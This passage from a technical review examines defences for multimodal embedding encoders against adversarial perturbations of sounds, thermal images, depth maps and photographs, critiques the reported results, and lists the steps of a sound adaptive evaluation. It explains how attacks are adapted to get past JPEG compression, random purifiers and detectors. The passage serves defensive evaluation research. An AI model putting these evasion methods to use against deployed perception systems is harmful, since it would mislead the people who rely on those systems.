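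LanguageBind's depth script has the same weakness if the user sets no maximum distance. In a room whose farthest wall is 4 metres away, a chair at 2.5 metres has a value of 0.63. A single false return at 40 metres would lower it to 0.06 and shrink every other value by the same factor. An attack on one point could change the whole map by much more than any budget in the digital tests allows. The training command prevents this by setting a fixed maximum of 10 metres.

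Real depth maps have holes where a surface absorbs the sensor's light, reflects it away or lets it through, and an attacker can create more by masking the light that returns to the sensor. The effect on an encoder depends on how the preprocessing code handles these holes. Many depth files store a missing value as zero. LanguageBind's script raises zero to one centimetre, so a hole looks like an object almost touching the sensor. ImageBind's preparation fills gaps before encoding, so a chair whose returning light was masked may merge with the wall behind it. The same interference would give the two encoders very different maps, and a test that edits only valid depth values would miss both effects.

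## Tests of defences

Retraining LanguageBind's audio encoder on attacked sounds raised its accuracy under attack from 19% to 41% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but made little difference at 4/255. Researchers report much larger gains for thermal images, with accuracies of 90% or more under attack. Those figures are much less reliable, because one set appears to come from 20 images and the other from attacks that probably weren't designed to get around the defence. None of the tests covers a depth encoder.

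### Keeping attacked embeddings near the originals

Adversarial training means attacking an encoder during training and teaching it to handle the results. An early version for CLIP, called TeCoA, taught the image encoder to match attacked photographs with the correct class text. It needs labels, and Lu notes that it makes CLIP less accurate on other kinds of images. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues proposed an alternative without labels, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). It keeps a frozen copy F₀ of the original encoder and trains a second copy F to minimise

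$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert F(z)-F_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

At each step, an attack searches for the altered input z whose embedding is farthest from the original embedding, and training then reduces that distance. Because z can also be the unaltered input, the loss also limits how far the embeddings of unaltered inputs can drift.

Text doesn't appear in this loss, but a small distance between embeddings guarantees a small change in similarity to any text t:

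$$\big|\cos(F(z),t)-\cos(F_0(x),t)\big|\le\frac{2}{\lVert F_0(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert F(z)-F_0(x)\rVert_2$$

The difference between the two cosines cannot exceed the distance between the two embeddings once both have length one. Scaling them to length one can at most double their distance, measured relative to the original length. (The same bound holds with the length of F(z) in the denominator, so the smaller of the two limits applies.)

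If an attack moves an embedding of length 10 by 0.3, its cosine with any text changes by at most 0.06. For the barking clip, the cosine with "a dog barking" can fall by at most 0.06 and the cosine with "a classical concert" can rise by at most 0.06. The gap of 0.14 therefore shrinks by at most 0.12, and the label stays the same. To guarantee the label by this bound, training would have to keep attacks from moving the embedding by more than 3.5% of its original length. An encoder can do well even with larger movements, because most directions change the two cosines by much less than the worst case.

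The bound doesn't certify a trained encoder. Certification would require knowing the largest distance any attacker could reach, and the attack used in training may find a smaller one.

### Matching the similarities to every text anchor

Lu applied FARE to LanguageBind's encoders and then added a second training stage, which together make up RLBind. The second stage compares an input with its attacked version by their similarities s to all C class anchors, and penalises the differences:

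$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big(s_i^{\text{clean}}-s_i^{\text{attacked}}\big)^2$$

For the barking clip, the attack changed the three cosines from 0.30, 0.16 and 0.09 to 0.20, 0.27 and 0.09, so this loss is (0.0100 + 0.0121 + 0)/3, or about 0.007. An encoder that gave every sound the same three similarities would have a loss of zero but could not tell sounds apart. The second stage therefore also includes two cross-entropy losses that reward the correct label, one for clean inputs and one for attacked inputs.

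FARE penalises any movement of the embedding, while the matching loss penalises only movements that change its similarity to a class anchor. LanguageBind's embeddings have 768 values and the thermal task has two anchors, so the matching loss leaves at least 766 directions unprotected. Protecting the anchor directions is enough for classifying people and streets, but an attacker could still use the unprotected ones against free-text search. Lu tested only classification with the classes used in training.

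On photographs, the only modality where Lu tested the parts of the loss separately, most of the second stage's benefit comes from ordinary adversarial training with labels, and the matching loss adds little. With training at 2/255, the two cross-entropy losses alone gave 56.12% accuracy against attacks of the same size, and adding the matching loss raised this to 56.76%. With training at 4/255, the matching loss raised accuracy against 2/255 attacks more, from 49.48% to 51.62%.

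The table shows the percentage of sounds and thermal images classified correctly. The number in each encoder's name gives the training budget, so FARE2 and RLBind2 were trained at 2/255.

| LanguageBind encoder | Sounds, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Thermal, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75 | 19.45 | 14.25 | 81.66 | 23.86 | 21.22 |
| FARE2 | 88.25 | 38.50 | 17.25 | 68.55 | 48.68 | 48.43 |
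| FARE4 | 83.75 | 26.25 | 14.50 | 62.52 | 48.97 | 48.81 |
| RLBind2 | 88.50 | 41.25 | 18.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| RLBind4 | 92.50 | 34.25 | 18.00 | 85.00 | 85.00 | 85.00 |

For sounds, the improvement at 2/255 is too large to be chance, but most of it comes from FARE. RLBind2 classifies only 11 more of the 400 test clips correctly than FARE2. At 4/255 it classifies 72 clips correctly, compared with 57 for the undefended encoder, a difference that could be chance. RLBind2 also classifies 25 fewer unaltered clips correctly than the undefended encoder, although it was trained on labelled sounds from the same 50 classes.

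On sounds, FARE4 did worse than FARE2 at both budgets and barely better than no defence at 4/255, even though training at the larger budget helps most at that budget on photographs. The audio encoder probably had too little training. Lu trained for a single pass over the data, which for audio was about 1,600 clips, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. RLBind2 raised accuracy on photographs at 4/255 from 2.84% to 28.49%, a gain of about 26 points, compared with about 4 points on sounds.

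Lu also found that updating all the weights of the image encoder, instead of using LoRA, raised RLBind4's accuracy on photographs at 4/255 from 33.23% to 57.49%. If more audio data were available, a similar comparison for sounds would show whether the weak result comes from the method or from too little training.

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that adversarial training would make these encoders noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs, because data pairing several modalities is sparse. They also pointed out that a fine-grained task may require separating inputs whose embeddings are closer together than those of an input and its attacked version. Lu's first stage supports the prediction for sounds and thermal images, where accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 6 to 19 points.

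### Why the thermal scores are weak evidence

RLBind2's thermal accuracy of 90.00% at all three settings probably means 18 correct images out of 20, because Lu sampled ten examples per class for the second stage and LLVIP has two classes. RLBind4's 85.00% would then be 17 out of 20. The paper doesn't give the size of this test set, but the video scores support the inference. All six second-stage video accuracies correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 190, which fits a dataset with 20 categories and at most ten test videos in each.

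With 18 of 20 correct, the encoder's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The gain on clean images, from 81.66% to 90%, could therefore be due to chance. The difference under attack is too large for chance. However, the encoder was still correct at 4/255 on every image it got right at 2/255, which could mean either that it is very robust or that the attack didn't work on it. Lu does not state whether the test inputs came from a new attack on the finished encoder or from one on an earlier version.

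FARE's thermal scores under attack, which Lu measured on the full test set, lie between 48.4% and 49.0%, but they are weak evidence of robustness. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score about 50% on this two-class task, and no attack could reduce its accuracy. In the LLVIP sample that Liao and colleagues used, the smaller class appears to contain 48.6% of the images, which is close to FARE's scores. FARE may therefore have produced an encoder that gives nearly every image the same label under attack. Publishing the accuracy for each class would settle this.

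### Small trained heads on frozen encoders

Liao and colleagues left UniBind's encoders unchanged and added a small neural network, or head, after each one. The head corrects the encoder's embedding before it is compared with the class anchors. Training a head took less than three hours on one consumer graphics card for every modality except video, which took about 16.

In the first stage, the head learns to reproduce the embeddings of clean inputs. In the second, it learns from inputs attacked at 8/255, with one of three losses:

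- **L2** moves the corrected embedding of an attacked input towards the clean embedding, as in FARE.
- **Cross-entropy** moves it towards the correct class anchor and away from the others.
- **InfoNCE** pulls inputs of the same class together, whether clean or attacked, and pushes other inputs away.

The paper says that only the cross-entropy version uses class labels, but its formula for InfoNCE also uses them to decide which inputs belong together. The table compares the medium-sized heads by the percentage of inputs classified correctly.

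| Head on UniBind | Thermal, clean | Thermal, 8/255 | Sounds, clean | Sounds, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 0.2 | 70.6 | 1.5 |
| L2 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 19.5 | 30.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 74.5 | 98.6 | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| InfoNCE | 83.5 | 17.6 | 63.5 | 15.1 |

Even if the reported results are accepted, UniBind misclassifies 30 more of every 100 ordinary sound clips with the cross-entropy head than without it. The rule for stopping training encouraged this trade-off, because it gave accuracy under attack three times the weight of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy on sounds also depends heavily on the head's size, and was only 23.4% with a smaller head and 17.3% with a larger one.

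Liao and colleagues also tried training only a LoRA correction to each head. With cross-entropy, this kept accuracy on clean sounds at 70.5%, almost the same as without a head, but accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.3%. The head either changed the embeddings enough to reduce accuracy on clean sounds or gave almost no protection.

The ESC-50 test may also share clips with the training data. Liao and colleagues trained the head on the full dataset of 2,000 clips and tested it on 1,000. Unless they removed the test clips from training, the head was trained on every clip in the test.

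### Attacked inputs that score higher than clean ones

Accuracy under the strongest possible attack can never exceed clean accuracy. An attacker is free to change nothing, so an image that the encoder already gets wrong counts as a success for the attacker. Every change permitted at 2/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the budget grows:

$$A(8/255)\le A(4/255)\le A(2/255)\le A(0)$$

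With the cross-entropy head, accuracy on thermal images rises with the perturbation limit, from 74.5% on clean images to 93.0% at 2/255, 97.6% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. At least 241 of the 1,000 images must therefore have been misclassified when clean and classified correctly after the 8/255 attack. The attack missed errors on these images that it could have caused by leaving them unchanged.

The inequalities give tighter upper limits on accuracy than the published scores. Accuracy on thermal images at 8/255 cannot be higher than 74.5%. For sounds, the published score at 2/255 is 35.4%, so the true accuracy at 8/255 cannot be higher, although the table gives 48.3%. Neither limit shows how far accuracy would fall under a proper attack.

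A head can produce such scores by learning to recognise the attack. In the thermal test, an attack always pushes the embedding of a person image towards "background" and that of a background image towards "person". If attacked embeddings fall in regions where clean ones never occur, the head can learn to reverse the label there. Attacked embeddings become easier to recognise as the perturbation grows, which would explain why accuracy rises with the budget. The reversal would also work best at 8/255, the budget used in training.

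Liao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They describe a plot of UniBind's thermal embeddings in which clean images and images attacked at each of the three strengths form distinct groups. With the cross-entropy head, the average cosine between a sound and its correct class anchor rises from 0.45 for clean clips to 0.53 for clips attacked at 8/255, so the attack makes the sounds easier for the head to recognise.

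The results depend heavily on how the researchers made the attacked inputs. The paper's formula for the cross-entropy version defines the attack as the worst change to the input with the head in place, but its description of the experiments says that the head trained on pairs "offline-generated" with APGD, meaning in advance. The paper does not say whether the researchers ran AutoAttack again on the encoder and head together for the final test. The accuracies suggest that they reused inputs made against the undefended encoder, because AutoAttack normally counts an input as an error if the system already gets the clean version wrong.

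On thermal images, the InfoNCE head's scores fall as expected, from 83.5% to 42.3%, 26.7% and 17.6%. This makes them more believable, but a reused attack could also produce falling scores. InfoNCE includes clean inputs in every batch, so the head cannot improve its loss just by treating all inputs as attacked.

Even a well-trained head cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. If an attacker alters a recording of a dog until the encoder gives it the same embedding as an ordinary recording of a tiger, the head must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one. CrossFire came close to matching embeddings in this way on ImageBind's audio encoder, which UniBind can reuse. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that frozen encoders may not be enough when an attack corrupts the embedding severely.

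### Compressing and transforming the input

A program can try to remove the perturbation before encoding, without changing the encoder. JPEG compression, for example, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by the strengths of 64 patterns, and rounds each strength to a multiple of some step size. With a step of 20, a strength of 41 becomes 40. If an attack raises the strength to 47, it still rounds to 40, which removes the perturbation.

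Zhang and colleagues tested compression on photographs altered at 16/255. It reduced the success rate of their illusions from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. They then adapted the attack to find changes that survive compression. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. In the example, raising the strength to 51 would make it round to 60, so compression would double the attacker's change from 10 to 20.

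After JPEG compression, the adapted illusions succeeded in 88% of cases on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. Their average cosine similarity with the target on ImageBind was 0.40, compared with 0.77 for ordinary illusions without compression, but this was higher than the similarity between unaltered photographs and their correct labels. JPEG compression makes the attack harder, which might matter for tasks that need a closer match, such as image generation, but it does not stop a classification attack.

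Zhang and colleagues also tried detecting illusions by comparing an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred or mirrored ones. On ImageBind, the average cosine similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images, 0.37 for illusions and 0.78 for illusions adapted to JPEG. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a detector that flags images below 0.78 would miss half of the adapted illusions and falsely flag about 7% of ordinary images. An attacker who also trained against the detector would probably do better.

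Dou and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning inputs altered by CrossFire. Their study includes the only published audio test of the cleaning defences covered here. The attack's perturbation budgets were 16/255 for photographs and 0.05 for sounds. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures and texts that matched the attacker's target.

| Input | Treatment | Pictures | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
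| Photographs | None | 98 | 87 |
| Photographs | Double the size | 97 | 87 |
| Photographs | Halve the size | 97 | 85 |
| Photographs | Rotate by a random angle | 97 | 86 |
| Photographs | JPEG compression | 91 | 79 |
| Photographs | Denoise with a diffusion model | 87 | 75 |
| Sounds | None | 94 | 86 |
| Sounds | Denoise with a conditional diffusion model | 89 | 81 |

The attack was not adapted to any of these treatments, so an attacker who knew about them would probably succeed more often. Doubling the image size was unlikely to help, because ImageBind's preprocessing shrinks pictures to a fixed size. The audio denoiser made the attack fail on only about five more clips in a hundred. Dou and colleagues chose it because it handles Gaussian noise well, but an adversarial perturbation can differ greatly from random noise because it follows a pattern that the encoder responds to. They don't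 report how the denoiser affects unaltered sounds.

JPEG's small effect in this test is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' result. Different compression settings could explain the discrepancy, or Dou and colleagues' use of a single target for every input. The same uncertainty applies to the audio result, which no one has repeated with varied targets.

A denoising network is also a new target for attackers, as Schwarzer and colleagues showed for speech. They attacked only the denoisers, so it remains an open question how well a single attack could pass through a denoiser and fool the encoder behind it.

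### Purification with a generative model

A generative model trained on ordinary pictures can rebuild an altered picture so that it is closer to the training data. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) uses this to defend ImageBind against illusions in photographs. The paper compares three models: an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to a short code and restores it; a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds randomness to the code; and a diffusion model, which adds noise to the picture and removes it step by step. Its preferred method rebuilds the picture ten times, runs the rest of the program on each version, and takes the most common answer.

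The downstream program generated a picture from each embedding, and a classifier labelled each picture. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the attacker's target or the original content.

| Treatment | Attacked: target | Attacked: original | Unaltered: original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 42 |
| JPEG compression | 0 | 25 | 37 |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 0 | 32 | 36 |
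| Diffusion model, once | 0 | 25 | 39 |
| VAE, once | 0 | 22 | 43 |
| Diffusion model, ten votes | 0 | 34 | 45 |
| VAE, ten votes | 0 | 43 | 46 |

Every treatment in the table stopped these illusions from reaching their target, as expected, since the attack wasn't designed to get past any of them. The treatments differ in how well they restore the original content. Used once, the VAE did slightly worse than JPEG, and it did better only with voting. The picture generator is random, so voting over several generated pictures could help regardless of how the input was treated, but Akbarian and colleagues did not report results for ten votes with JPEG or with no treatment.

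Voting also affects the running time. The paper reports 0.3 seconds for the VAE and 18.3 seconds for the rest of the program, an overhead below 2%. But if the program has to process all ten versions, one answer takes about three minutes. Zero-shot classification doesn't generate pictures, so the VAE would make up a much larger share of its total time.

Akbarian and colleagues ran one adaptive attack, which optimised each picture through the VAE for up to 3,000 steps. They counted a picture as successful if its cosine similarity with the target reached 0.8. None did, and most stayed below 0.19. The threshold was very strict, since attacks without the defence had succeeded at an average of 0.52, but pictures below 0.19 would probably have failed under a looser threshold too.

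This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the defence withstands an informed attacker. According to the paper, the VAE "disrupts the gradient flow", so the optimiser may have missed perturbations that would work. Because the VAE is random, a gradient from one run may be inaccurate for the next. An attacker could average gradients over many runs, or compute them as though the VAE returned its input unchanged, a common shortcut when purification alters the picture only slightly. A gradient-free attack would also help show whether poor gradients are the main obstacle.

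Akbarian and colleagues did not test audio, depth or thermal inputs. An image VAE could probably process a thermal image or depth map copied into three channels, so a first test would take little work. But the purifier might remove real information. In a depth map, smoothing the edge between a chair at 2.5 metres and a wall at 4 metres creates points at 3 metres, where there is nothing.

### Guarantees and their limits

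A certified defence proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer. One method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range after every layer. If the correct class scores highest throughout the final range, the answer is safe from all attacks within that limit, including unknown ones.

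Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why a shared embedding space is difficult to certify. Certification methods are defined for classifiers, while the developer of a general encoder doesn't know which texts its users will compare. One could instead require that inputs within a distance δ of each other have embeddings within a distance γ, but no value of δ suits every input. They show a change larger than 0.3 per pixel that leaves a picture looking much the same, and a smaller one that turns it into a visibly different picture. A δ below 0.3 would miss the first change, while a larger δ would require similar embeddings for two different pictures.

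Thermal images illustrate the conflict. ImageBind's average gap between "person" and "street" is 0.022. Suppose the two anchors have a cosine of 0.6, so they are about 0.89 apart. Guaranteeing a typical label against perturbations of 2/255 would then require that the embedding move by at most 0.022/0.89, or about 0.025. If the same limit on sensitivity held for all inputs, two images that differ by at most 0.1 at any pixel would need embeddings with a cosine of at least 0.95. With a camera range of 40 °C, 0.1 corresponds to 4 °C. A warmly dressed pedestrian may differ from the street by no more than that, so the encoder would have to give nearly the same embedding to the street with and without the pedestrian.

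Training could relax this requirement by widening the gap. Small guarantees would still be useful. A certificate at 2/255 for a fixed list of sounds would rule out every attack in the corresponding untargeted test, even if it didn't cover larger changes. Zhang and colleagues knew of no multi-modal encoder with certified robustness, and none of the later defences discussed here provides it.

### What a convincing test needs

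An adaptive evaluation treats the defence as part of the system under attack. For these encoders, it would involve the following steps.

1. **Attack the finished system.** The attack should run after training ends and include any head, purifier, detector or vote. Inputs made against the undefended encoder only show how the defence handles an attacker who doesn't know about it.
2. **Make the gradients usable.** The evaluator should replace rounding with a smooth function and average over the random choices that the defence makes.
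3. **Vary the attack.** The test should include a gradient-free method such as Square, several starting points, and inputs that fooled an earlier version of the system.
4. **Compare budgets.** Accuracy should never rise with the budget, and a working attack should reduce it to zero once the attacker may replace the whole input.
5. **Use enough new inputs.** At an accuracy near 50%, 20 images give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, 400 give 5, and 1,000 give 3. The test inputs should not appear in training, and a two-class test should report each class separately.
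6. **Measure the cost.** Clean accuracy should include classes and search texts that the defence did not train on, because the encoder's main advantage is that it works without task-specific training.

The test should match the attack the system is likely to face. Training against changes of 4/255 in every pixel may not help against a cold patch that changes a small region of a thermal image by 51/255. A defence that works on spectrograms needs another test on waveforms. For depth maps, the evaluator should state the permitted error in centimetres and include missing values in the test.
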